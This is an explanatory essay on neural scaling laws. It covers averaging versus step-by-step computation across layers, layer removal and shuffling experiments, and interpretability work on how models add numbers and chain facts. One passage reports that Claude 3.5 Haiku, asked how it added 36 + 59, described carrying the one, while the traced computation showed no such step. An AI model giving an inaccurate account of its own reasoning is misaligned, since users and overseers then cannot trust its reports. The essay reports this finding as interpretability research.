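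Ho and colleagues handle this by averaging over the possible orders, a standard method from game theory. This gives definite percentages, but they don't show what would have happened if nobody had invented the transformer. Their preferred formula also uses the same exponents for every design, so if the transformer's main benefit was to make very large amounts of computation worth using, much of that benefit would be credited to computation. They acknowledge that their figure for the transformer could be too low for this reason.

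The choice of baseline causes a similar problem. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same trick, which doubles their efficiency at every size. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs of the same budget, but its advantage over ordinary transformers never grows, because nothing new is discovered after the first year.

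The slogan "it's just scale" omits that scale helped as much as it did because a design existed that could use it. On these estimates, an LSTM with the same budget would have gained much less.

### The part that belongs to the data

Besides size and design, better training text may explain some of the improvement. Patel and Han trained every combination of seven model recipes and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, newer data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. In this case the two contributions could be separated fairly well. At a slightly smaller budget, adding a fixed bonus for the recipe to a fixed bonus for the data accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

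The comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the switch to transformers, the largest known design change. The models were also tiny by current standards. Patel and Han suggest that careful text selection may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb worse material. They also suggest that new recipes mainly helped by stopping very large training runs from breaking down.

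Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than models trained on an older collection of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Patel and Han attribute this to the benchmarks, which mostly contain multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, where training on patents and court decisions helps little. A benchmark of legal questions might well have reversed the order, so "better data" in such a study means data that is better for the chosen test.

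None of these estimates covers what developers do after a model has learned to predict text. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering, improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in the computation for that first stage. So for a model released in 2026, the size of the network and its loss at the end of text-prediction training are poor guides to how well it will solve a hard problem.

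### Designs that add steps

Looping, like a chain of thought, gives a model more steps. It runs the same layers several times before each word, which makes it a useful test of the voting account because it adds computation without adding parameters. Looped layers are copies of one another, so if they were voters, they would share most of their errors, and averaging them should help little. Looping should help more if each pass works on the result of the one before.

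In early work, Kaplan and colleagues found that looped transformers did slightly better than ordinary ones of the same size but needed more computation per parameter, and Tay and colleagues found them hard to scale. Geiping and colleagues had more success in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), where they trained a 3.5-billion-parameter language model that can repeat a block of layers as often as the user chooses. More repetitions raised its scores on reasoning tests, until it was using about as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters.

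Looping has had the most success on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises its own draft answer. It solved 45% of the first version of the puzzles and 8% of the harder second version, ahead of several language models thousands of times its size. It can only solve the kind of puzzle it was trained on, so it can't replace a language model. But it is hard to explain how such a small network does well by repeating its steps if performance comes from errors cancelling out among many parts.

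The strongest recent argument for more steps comes from Q Labs, which promotes very deep networks as its own approach. In *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026), the lab points out that frontier models still have around 100 layers, as GPT-3 did six years earlier, while parameters and data have grown by orders of magnitude. Stacking more layers doesn't work well by itself, because the later layers of a standard transformer tend towards doing nothing. Q Labs addresses this by starting training with a shallow network and deepening it partway through, and by rescaling the running state at intervals and adding back the output of an earlier block.

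*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) gives the underlying results. Loss above the floor falls as a power of computation, and the paper's design changes raised the exponent from 0.1112 to 0.1168. The effect of this small increase compounds with scale. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, a standard transformer needs 1.6 times as much computation as the new design to reach the same loss, and this ratio grows by about 12% with every tenfold increase in budget, to a projected 3.1 times at 10²⁶.

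The projection covers six orders of magnitude and is sensitive to a small difference between two fitted numbers. If the true difference were half as large, the projected advantage would fall from a factor of 3.1 to about 2.2. Chen and colleagues also report that their 7.4-billion-parameter model matched a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on a collection of benchmarks with about 20 times less computation. Most of that factor probably has causes other than the design, because the advantage over a standard transformer they trained themselves never exceeds 3.1, even in the projection, and the GPT-3 model dates from 2020, when data and training recipes were worse.

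Q Labs also reports that language models kept improving up to 128 layers at fixed width, but adding layers at fixed width also adds parameters, so this experiment does not separate the effect of depth from that of size. The lab's most vivid example is a 2025 result by Wang and colleagues, which Q Labs reproduced in part, on simulated robots that learn by trial and error. An agent with a 4-layer network falls over or throws itself towards its goal. With 16 layers it walks upright, and with 256 it folds itself over a wall that blocks its way. Averaging should produce steadier versions of the same behaviour, whereas this behaviour looks new, although a robot controller is very different from a language model.

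### Hybrid and sparse designs

Developers have also gone back to the LSTM's basic idea of keeping a running summary of fixed size. Attention compares each word with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts, so many recent models use it in only some of their layers. The other layers either keep such a summary or look only at a short window of text. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) counts Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi-K3 among these hybrid models.

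*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares ordinary transformers, networks made only of summary layers, and hybrids with three summary layers for every attention layer, changing only the architecture. Across sizes from 60 million to 760 million parameters, the hybrids needed less data and less computation than the transformers. These are small models, and the advantage at frontier scale is a projection. Comparisons of these designs also need to test long documents, because loss on short passages gives little idea of how a model handles long ones. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) therefore fits two separate scaling laws to each hybrid, one for ordinary loss and one for performance on long documents.

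According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), the summary layers in a hybrid model determine what information is needed, and the attention layers retrieve it. The two kinds of layer are therefore not interchangeable in the way equal voters would be, although averaging might still occur within each group.

Sparse designs make "size" ambiguous. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing network sends each word to a few of many alternative blocks and the others stay idle, so the model's parameters don't all vote on every word. One such model in Tay and colleagues' comparison had 2 billion parameters, nine times as many as a standard transformer that needed nearly as much computation per pass. Its loss was lower, 1.66 against 1.75, but the two scored almost the same on SuperGLUE, 74.1 and 74.0. Gundlach and colleagues put the usual saving in computation from such designs at about twofold,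 a figure they took from earlier literature and did not test.

### Whether the curve reveals its cause

In the position paper *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that generic mechanisms fix the scaling exponents for all current language models. A central one is averaging across layers, which they say makes part of the loss fall as one over depth. Design and data would then change only the coefficients, *A* and *B* in the Chinchilla formula. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that old and new transformers improve at nearly the same rate fits this view. Chen and colleagues' results contradict it if the small difference in exponents is real. The LSTM's different slope is compatible with both positions, since Liu and Gore allow that other kinds of network could follow other laws.

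The estimated exponent matches the averaging claim rather well. If developers increase depth and width in proportion, the number of parameters, *N*, grows as the cube of the depth, so a loss that falls as one over depth falls as one over the cube root of *N*. That implies an exponent of 0.333. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate 0.348, with a standard error of 0.02.

But quite different causes can produce similar curves. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found scaling laws in transformers trained to predict random walks, which are sequences of steps from point to point in a graph. They also reproduced several of the main published results for ordinary language using transformers with only two layers, so the smooth fall in loss with size cannot depend on averaging over dozens of layers. The voting account predicts an exponent near one third, but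 a network that works in some other way could have the same exponent.

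## Measuring what the layers do

Evidence from inside a network can narrow down the possible causes of the loss curve. Anyone can download an open model, feed it text and record its state after every layer. Liu and colleagues did this to choose between three hypotheses about what depth is for.

Under the hierarchy hypothesis, each layer adds a new level of abstraction, perhaps grammar first, then meaning, then reasoning. Easy words should need fewer layers than hard ones, and a deep model should have levels that a shallow model lacks. Under the smooth-path hypothesis, each layer moves the state one small step along a curve from input to answer, so more layers mean shorter steps and a closer fit to the curve. The averaging hypothesis applies the voting account to layers. Each layer makes a similar attempt at the whole task, and the errors partly cancel when the layers' outputs are added.

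### The angle between one state and the next

We can picture a state as an arrow in a many-dimensional space. The angle between the state's arrows before and after a layer measures how far that layer turned it. Liu and colleagues measured these angles on about two million tokens of web text, mostly in Pythia, a family of open models built for research. The results were broadly similar in two other families, Qwen-2.5 and OPT.

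In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters and 24 layers, the first and last layers turned the state by close to 90 degrees, and a typical middle layer turned it by about 26 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers all turned the state by about the same amount. For the other 0.4%, the state stopped changing early, as the hierarchy hypothesis predicts for easy words. But the tokens that Liu and colleagues checked in this group were the first tokens of documents, where the model has no earlier text to use.

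In the deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the state by a smaller angle, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Deeper models seem to divide much the same total movement into more steps, which counts against the hierarchy hypothesis for most layers. But the angle measures only how far a layer moved the state, not what the layer computed, so two layers with the same angle may do quite different things.

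To separate the other two hypotheses, Liu and colleagues compared the directions of successive updates. On a smooth path, each update should point in roughly the same direction as the one before. In the language models, neighbouring updates pointed in largely unrelated directions, which favours averaging. But nobody knew how closely updates would line up in a real smooth-path network, so the team worked out what each hypothesis implies for loss and then trained small networks whose workings they controlled.

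### From independent errors to one over depth

Suppose a network with *L* layers has to change the state by a total amount *F*. Each layer attempts the whole change, misses by an error *e*, and adds 1/*L* of its attempt to the state. After the last layer, the total change is

*F* + (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*_L) / *L*

The second term is an average of *L* errors. If the errors are independent, with mean zero and variance *s*², their average has variance *s*²/*L*, by the same formula as for voters. Since loss rises with the square of the error, the loss caused by limited depth is proportional to 1/*L*.

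Under the smooth-path hypothesis, loss falls faster with depth than it does under averaging. A straight step deviates from a curve roughly in proportion to the square of the step's length, so each of *L* steps has an error of about 1/*L*². If the errors are independent, they add up to about √*L* × 1/*L*², or 1/*L*³ᐟ², and squaring this gives a loss proportional to 1/*L*³. Doubling the number of layers would therefore cut that part of the loss to an eighth, compared with a half under averaging.

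### Toy networks with known workings

In the toy experiments, "student" networks with 6 to 48 layers learned to reproduce the outputs of a fixed, randomly generated "teacher" with 128 layers. Each student had the same width as its teacher, so any remaining error came from limited depth or limited training.

When all the teacher's layers were identical, its state followed a smooth path, and the loss of students with fewer layers eventually fell as 1/*L*³. When each layer had its own random parameters, the teacher's state moved like a random walk. Students then had no smooth path to approximate, and their loss fell as 1/*L*. Their layers also turned the state by similar amounts in nearly unrelated directions, as the language models' layers did.

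Liu and colleagues then gave the students a more accurate way of taking each step. This steepened the fall to about 1/*L*⁴ for students of smooth teachers but did not change it for the others, which is good evidence that the two groups were working differently.

However, students of smooth teachers also showed 1/*L* early in training. When the teacher put nearly all its probability on a few options, training became so slow that the students were still close to 1/*L* when the experiment ended. Language models often face targets of this kind, as in the Space Needle example, where hardly any word but "Seattle" will do. Liu and colleagues answer that their formula for real models has a separate term for limited training, so its depth term should describe fully trained networks, for which a smooth path would give 1/*L*³. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on the fit to separate the effect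 of depth from that of limited training. They acknowledge that they cannot strictly rule out another mechanism that would produce the same results.

### What doubling the depth buys

For real models, Liu and colleagues used results from the Chinchilla experiments. They left out the 40 runs with the highest loss, most of them at an early stage of training, and fitted a formula with separate penalties for width, depth and data to the remaining 203. The penalties fell with exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The formula's average error was 0.4%, and it was no higher on results not used in the fit.

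A depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3 is six standard errors below the value of 3 for a well-trained smooth path, but 1.5 would fit nearly as well as 1. When Liu and colleagues left the first and last layers out of the count, the exponent fell to 1.1 ± 0.2, a small shift in the direction they expected if only the middle layers average. Liu and Gore later obtained 0.97 ± 0.20, but they used the same Chinchilla runs, so any flaws in those data affect both estimates.

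Liu and Gore also fixed the exponents at their theoretical values and fitted only the other constants. With *m* for width and *D* for training tokens, the result is

loss = 1.785 + 381/*m* + 2.98/*L* + 1,084/*D*¹ᐟ³

A transformer has about 12 × *m*² × *L* parameters. We can use the two formulas to enlarge a model that trains on 470 billion tokens:

| | Starting model | Twice as deep | Twice as deep and twice as wide |
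|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| Width | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Parameters | 13 billion | 26 billion | 103 billion |
| Floor | 1.785 | 1.785 | 1.785 |
| Data penalty | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| Width penalty | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.047 |
| Depth penalty | 0.047 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Predicted loss | 2.06 | 2.04 | 1.99 |

Doubling the depth halves only the depth penalty, so total loss falls by about 1%. Halving the width penalty as well requires doubling the width, and the two changes together multiply the parameter count by eight. Neither change affects the data penalty or the loss floor.

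The starting model has the best proportions for its computing budget according to Liu and Gore's formula. With those proportions, the data, width and depth penalties are in the ratio 3:2:1. So even if averaging explains the whole depth penalty, it explains only a sixth of the loss above the floor. That share is uncertain, because fitting the same formula to Pythia models gives a depth constant of 7.26 instead of 2.98.

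The formula also explains why Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's proportions hardly matter. Whatever the layers do, if a network is too shallow for its size, its extra width makes up for most of what it lacks in depth. Liu and Gore calculate that width can therefore range from about 20 to 180 times the depth without raising the reducible loss by more than 5%.

A more serious limitation is that loss is an average over ordinary text, in which few words need a long inference. Suppose one word in a thousand does, and a deeper model raises the probability of the right word there from 1% to 50%. The loss on that word falls from 4.6 to 0.69, but average loss falls by only 0.004. The typical error of Liu and colleagues' fit is about twice that. A model could therefore use its layers as a chain on the words where reasoning matters most, and neither the fitted curve nor the average angles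 would show it.

### Width and crowded representations

Width has a larger penalty than depth, and Liu and Gore explain it without any voters, drawing on 2025 work by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Gore. A model has to track features such as whether a noun is plural or whether the passage is about Seattle, and there are far more of these features than there are numbers in the model's state. With one feature per number, a width of 4,096 would allow only 4,096 features. Networks fit in many more by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, because each active feature leaks a little into the others.

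The amount of leakage depends on the width, *m*. A feature's direction can be represented as an arrow of length 1, with one component along each of *m* perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of these components add up to 1, so they average 1/*m*. The squared overlap between two randomly chosen directions is therefore 1/*m* on average, and doubling the width halves it.

A committee's error follows the same curve, but it falls because more members estimate the same thing, whereas a wider network's error falls because its features have more room. In a model with the best proportions, limited width causes two thirds of the extra error from limited size. So on Liu and Gore's theory, most of the benefit of extra parameters comes from reduced crowding rather than cancelled errors.

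Another family of theories, which Liu and Gore describe as the mainstream, starts from the data. Text contains a few very common skills and facts and many rare ones. Models learn the common ones first, and loss falls as larger models learn rarer ones. Scale would then fill gaps in what a model knows, and the exponents would depend on how quickly the frequencies decline. Liu and Gore suggest that both kinds of theory may be right at different stages. One calculation from the statistics of language predicts a data exponent between 0.14 and 0.19, which matches early training, but the exponent later in training is closer to one third.

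### Why attention layers might average

Liu and colleagues' measurements don't explain why layers would make similar attempts. In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues look for the reason in a simplified network that consists almost entirely of attention. The network receives a list of labeled examples followed by a new, unlabeled input. It has to find the two examples most similar to the new input and output the average of their labels. Language models do something comparable when they find an earlier matching passage and copy what followed it.

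An attention layer scores each example for similarity and then mixes the labels according to the scores. In linear attention, the weights are proportional to the scores. Standard attention is nonlinear because it uses a function called softmax, which exponentiates the scores first and so exaggerates the differences between them. If three examples score 10, 8 and 2, weights in proportion to the scores are 50%, 40% and 10%. Softmax gives 88%, 12% and 0.03%, so the third example has almost no effect on the result.

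Linear attention could not exclude irrelevant examples, and its loss stopped improving after one or two layers. With nonlinear attention, loss kept falling roughly as 1/*L*, where *L* is the number of layers, towards a much lower floor. In one version of the task, the floor was about 23 for linear attention and 1.3 for nonlinear attention. Peng and colleagues varied the statistics of the inputs and found that loss fell roughly as 1/*L* each time.

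Their explanation is that every softmax layer has its own rule for judging similarity. Each rule picks out roughly the right examples but fails on some lists, and different rules fail on different lists. Peng and colleagues compared a one-layer network with a 256-layer one on 10,240 new lists and found that the extra layers mainly made the network more reliable. The single layer was slightly more accurate on the lists that suited it best, but its errors were much larger on the hardest lists.

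For this network, they derive an exact equation:

loss = *C* + (*A* − *C*)/*L*

*A* is the average squared error of a single layer, and *C* is the average product of two different layers' errors. If *A* is 10 and *C* is 1, the loss is 10 with one layer, 1.9 with ten and 1.09 with a hundred. The loss follows the variance formula for correlated voters, except that *C* also includes any constant bias the layers share. The layers share an error here because the target weights are exactly one half, one half and zero for everything else, and softmax always produces smoothly graded weights, so it cannot match them consistently.

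The 1/*L* law depends on the experimental finding that *A* and *C* settle to constants as the network grows. As Peng and colleagues point out, the equation alone does not imply the law. The equation would hold for any set of errors, and if *A* and *C* kept changing as the network grew, loss would follow some other curve.

The main experiments also call for caution because the network was built as a committee. Every layer worked from the same unchanging list, and the network added 1/*L* of each layer's result to a total. This design could show how well a committee of attention layers works, but not whether a language model contains one. Peng and colleagues therefore relaxed it in several ways. When each layer's input included the results of earlier layers, loss still fell approximately as 1/*L*, though they could test only moderate depths. In another variant, layers could also revise the examples.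 Extra depth still helped when the answer depended on two examples, but not when it depended on sixteen, because layers that could revise one another's material reached a low loss in a few steps. Peng and colleagues do not claim that full language models must work in the same way.

### Removing, shuffling and copying layers

Interfering with a trained model tests more directly whether its layers are interchangeable. This approach predates large language models. In 2016, Veit, Wilber and Belongie argued that residual networks, which add each layer's output to a running state, behave like ensembles of fairly shallow networks. A signal can go through each layer or around it, so two layers give four possible routes and 24 layers give nearly 17 million. Deleting a layer removes half of these routes, whereas in a network without bypasses it would remove the only route.

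Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged the 32 layers of Llama2-7B, a language model from Meta, without any further training. Skipping an early layer was catastrophic. The middle layers were far more tolerant, and for those we can compare the results with what a committee of equal, independent voters would do:

| Change to the middle layers | Prediction for equal voters | Result |
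|---|---|---|
| Skip some of them | Slightly noisier answers | Gradual decline |
| Run them in reverse or random order | No change | Gradual decline, but better than skipping |
| Give them all the same input and average their outputs | No change | Gradual decline, except for a steep fall on maths word problems |
| Replace them all with copies of the centre layer | The accuracy of one voter | Worst of all, soon no better than guessing |

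The gradual decline and the finding that layers still contribute when they run in the wrong order both fit the voting account, but the result from using copies of one layer does not. If every middle layer estimated the same change to the state, copies of one layer would lose the benefit of averaging but still supply a rough estimate, which should beat skipping the layers altogether. Instead, the copies did much worse than skipping. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers use a common representation but do different things with it.

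Their parallel experiment comes closest to turning the model into a real committee, and it gives more evidence that the layers work in sequence. Performance improved markedly when they fed the averaged output back into the same group of layers, so that the group ran three times. The more layers they ran in parallel, the more rounds the model needed. Some layers evidently depend on the results of others.

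Order mattered most for maths word problems and for ARC, a set of science exam questions, and least for tests of everyday common sense. Sun and colleagues suggest that some step-by-step reasoning takes place within a single forward pass. The maths result may also arise because word problems require long written solutions, and the effects of slight damage accumulate from word to word. If a damaged model gets each of 100 words right 99% of the time, it gets all of them right only 37% of the time. It has far fewer chances to make a mistake on a multiple-choice question.

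Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of layers and then trained the models briefly to repair the damage. In some models, they could remove up to half the layers before scores on question-answering tests fell much. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) note in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that the same did not hold for maths. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that shallow layers dominate when a test measures only the probabilities a model assigns to given answers, but that middle and deep layers are essential when the model has to reason or write the answer itself. Multiple-choice scores may therefore understate how much a layer matters to users.

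In 2024, Lad, Lee and colleagues deleted and swapped layers in several model families and proposed that the layers work in four stages. In their account, the first layers assemble pieces of words into words, the second group builds up features, the third combines features into candidate predictions, and the last suppresses what is irrelevant. They called the third stage "prediction ensembling", which would confine the voting to one part of the network.

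These stages resemble the groups of layers that Liu and colleagues allow for. In their view, adding layers enlarges the groups without creating new ones. To illustrate this, they gave a 36-layer Pythia model the sentence about the Space Needle and scrambled its input for the words "space needle". They then restored one internal state at a time and recorded which restorations made "Seattle" likely again. The effective ones were at the landmark's name in an earlier group of layers and at "downtown" in a later group.

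The two groups are good evidence of a division of labour, but weaker evidence of averaging within each group. Once any layer has added a fact to the running state, the fact stays there, so restoring the state at a later layer restores the fact too. The experiment would therefore show a broad band even if a single layer added the fact. For evidence of averaging, Liu and colleagues rely instead on how recovery fluctuates from layer to layer, measured on one sentence in one model.

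### Whether harder questions use more layers

If layers form a chain, a problem with more steps should use more of them. Csordás and colleagues looked for this in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, and found that the effect of skipping a layer changed sharply around the middle of the network. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the computations of later layers a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Next-word prediction got worse by about the same amount in both cases.

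The clearest sign of voting in any of these experiments is that layers affect the answer but hardly affect one another, and this is true only in the second half of the model. Layers in the first half appear to build on one another, and they supply nearly all the information that the model uses for later words.

Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models use more layers on longer problems. In arithmetic examples, every number in the problem stopped mattering at about the same depth, whereas a model working step by step would need the numbers for its last step later than those for its first. They also trained simple mathematical maps from the states of a shallow Qwen model to those of a deeper one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. As in the Pythia models, the deeper network seemed to stretch the same computation over more layers. Training methods rather than the architecture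 may cause this, since *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports better use of depth in models that started shallow and gained layers during training.

Training a model to reason at length does not seem to change the pattern. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) compared Qwen-2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with versions that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to write long chains of thought. They looked for the layer at which a network stops erasing features from its state and starts strengthening them. On problems from a high-school maths contest, that was layer 46 of 64 in the largest model, with or without the reasoning training. Easier tests gave similar depths. Hu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models improve by writing more steps, not by computing more deeply for each word.

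Some of their measures are unstable, as they acknowledge. One measure put the transition in the smallest reasoning model at layer 20 for common-sense questions, layer 24 for contest problems and layer 1 for school maths. The reasoning models had learned by imitating another model's output, so the result may not apply to models that developers train directly by reward.

In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test and got a partly different answer. They wrote short family stories containing a chain of 2 to 10 relationships, such as one person being another's son and the son having a sister. The model had to name the relationship between the first and last person in a single word, so it had to work out the answer in one forward pass. To track its progress, they converted the state after each layer directly into word probabilities,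 skipping the remaining layers. This technique, called the logit lens, comes from nostalgebraist, the blogger who described scaling as de-noising.

In most of the smaller models, the right answer began to emerge at the same layer however long the story was. In several of the largest, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Microsoft's reasoning model Phi-4-Reasoning, it emerged several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Curth and colleagues call the evidence limited, but suggest that Hu and colleagues could have missed the effect because they defined levels of difficulty loosely and averaged their measures over all the words of long answers. Most words in a solution to a hard problem are easy to predict, so the average hides the few that are not.

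The last layers do not always improve an answer. On stories with ten links, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the right word first up to 50% of the time at some intermediate layers but only 10% of the time at the final layer, where it often ranked a blank first instead. Curth and colleagues think this may be partly because the prompts lacked the format the model was trained on.

They also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on a thousand such stories. When training could make only small changes to the attention parameters and none to the others, the models solved short and long stories at about the same depth. When training could change every parameter, answers to longer stories emerged later in the network, as they would in a chain. So an ordinary transformer can learn to use its layers in sequence if a task requires it. But these models lost their general language ability, and they did worse on stories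 longer than any in their training. Curth and colleagues suggest that the training stories had already taken up all the layers, leaving none for further links.

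## Tracing how a model computes particular answers

Averages over ordinary text can hide step-by-step computation that occurs on only a few words, so researchers also study how a model produces individual answers. They choose a prompt, look for the internal parts that affect the answer, predict what changing one of those parts will do, and then change it.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the basic experiment with two prompts, "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =". The researchers record a model's internal values while it processes the second sum. Then they run the model on the first sum and overwrite the values of one part with the recorded ones. If 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely, that part carries information that helps determine the answer. If nothing changes, either the part is irrelevant to this sum or another part can perform the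 same function. Researchers call the parts that matter for a task a circuit.

Many of these experiments examine parts smaller than a layer. Besides attention, a transformer layer has an MLP, which consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, called its activation, from the model's state. It then multiplies a fixed list of values by that number and adds the result to the state, which can raise or lower the scores of particular next words.

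### A sum assembled from clues

Arithmetic circuits look the most like a vote. Nikankin and colleagues studied four open models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B. A few attention components copy the two numbers and the operation to the position where the answer will appear. MLP neurons in the second half of the network then raise the score of the right answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to answer correctly.

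Simple rules described 91% of these neurons. One neuron fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. To see how such rules combine on 226 − 68, suppose that this neuron adds one point to every answer in its range, a second adds one point to every answer that ends in 8, and a third adds one point to every answer from 140 to 160.

| Possible answer | In 150–180 | Ends in 8 | In 140–160 | Points |
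|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 172 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

None of the three neurons identifies the answer by itself, but only 158 fits all three. The model converts scores into probabilities with softmax, so a one-point lead makes 158 about 2.7 times as likely as 168. With ten neurons of each kind, the lead would be ten points, and 158 would be about 22,000 times as likely as 168.

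Nikankin and colleagues tested this picture by switching neurons off, and found that different sums depend on different neurons. When they silenced all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on sums that fit the rule fell from about 95% by only 29 points on average, because the remaining rules still supported the right answer. Accuracy on other sums fell less. They then silenced neurons from several of the rules that applied to each sum. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while silencing as many randomly chosen arithmetic neurons did far less damage.

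In a comparison of 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 it got wrong, the wrong sums had more neurons with an applicable rule on average. If neurons were voters, we might expect the wrong sums to have fewer. But the applicable neurons in the wrong sums gave the right answer slightly less support in total, because some failed to fire when they should have or raised the right number's score too little.

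### Adding by turning dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave a more orderly account of addition in three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. They found that a model's state for a number includes its position on four dials, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units, and a component that grows steadily with the number. Mathematically, the position of the number *a* on a dial that repeats every *T* units is the pair

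cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)

A circle combined with a steady rise makes a helix. On the dial that repeats every ten units, 36 and 56 are both at 6. To add 59 to 36, the model would turn that dial forward nine units from 6, past 0, to 5, while the dial that repeats every hundred units would end at 95.

To check that the models use these dials, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's state for the first number with a reconstruction from the helix alone, which takes nine components. At the best layer, the reconstruction raised the right answer's score 86% as much as the real state did. The figure was 37% for a polynomial curve with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no effect, so the helix's flexibility does not explain the result.

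GPT-J also does the addition in stages. Attention components, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers together. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the dial positions of the sum, and later MLPs convert those into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the dials, though, and they say this method may be one of several that a model uses at once.

The two accounts may describe one mechanism at different levels. A neuron that reads the ten-unit dial will fire on every tenth result, so it appears to follow a rule such as "the answer ends in 8". Nikankin and colleagues regard such repeating patterns as only part of the mechanism, because many of the neurons they studied follow other rules.

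The dials also reduce errors without any averaging. One unit is 3.6 degrees on the hundred-unit dial and 36 degrees on the ten-unit dial. A 10-degree disturbance would shift the reading by nearly three units on the first dial and by less than a third of a unit on the second. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use dials for accuracy, much as people write numbers in digits instead of using a slide rule.

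In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a third account, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs with 30 million "features", units they considered at the time easier to describe than neurons. They used it to diagram which features influence which others on a given prompt. The diagram is a hypothesis about the real model, which they tested by changing features in that model.

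For 36 + 59, the diagram has two main paths. One estimates the size of the result and gives "near 92". The other contains the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together the paths give 95. The model also uses this fact in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a list of scientific references, it helped the model work out that volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960 appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for this fact with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

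When asked how it had got 95, Claude described carrying the one, as children learn at school. The diagram showed no such step, so a model's written explanation of an answer can differ from the computation that produced it.

### Whether a clue is a vote

In all three accounts, many parts contribute to a sum. But Condorcet's voters all answer the same question, and each is right more often than wrong. When the model adds 36 + 59, the path for the last digit cannot distinguish 95 from 85. The path for rough size cannot reliably distinguish 95 from 94, so it cannot correct an error in the last digit.

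A majority vote becomes more reliable as independent voters are added, but an answer that needs every clue to be right becomes less reliable with each added clue. Three independent voters who are each right 95% of the time produce a right majority 99.3% of the time. An answer that needs three independent clues, each right 95% of the time, is right only 86% of the time.

Real circuits probably contain both arrangements. Several neurons may supply roughly the same clue, so their independent errors can cancel, and the model then combines that clue with different ones. This would explain why silencing one rule lowers accuracy without eliminating it. The voting account would then apply to neurons that supply the same clue, but not to how the model combines different clues.

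The measurements of whole layers can be interpreted in the same two ways. Liu and colleagues found that the updates from neighbouring layers point in unrelated directions and took this as a sign of averaging, but the same would happen if each layer added a different piece of information.

### Answers that depend on an earlier step

Lindsey and colleagues' clearest case of a chain is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

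The researchers checked each link in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital almost unchanged. Suppressing the "capital" features did the reverse. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The answer depended on the intermediate step, so the model was reasoning in the ordinary sense of the word, within a single forward pass.

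The diagram also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin alongside the indirect route, as if the model had partly memorised the pair. These two routes are closer to a vote than the two halves of the addition are, since each could produce "Austin" by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes of some kind in almost every prompt they examined.

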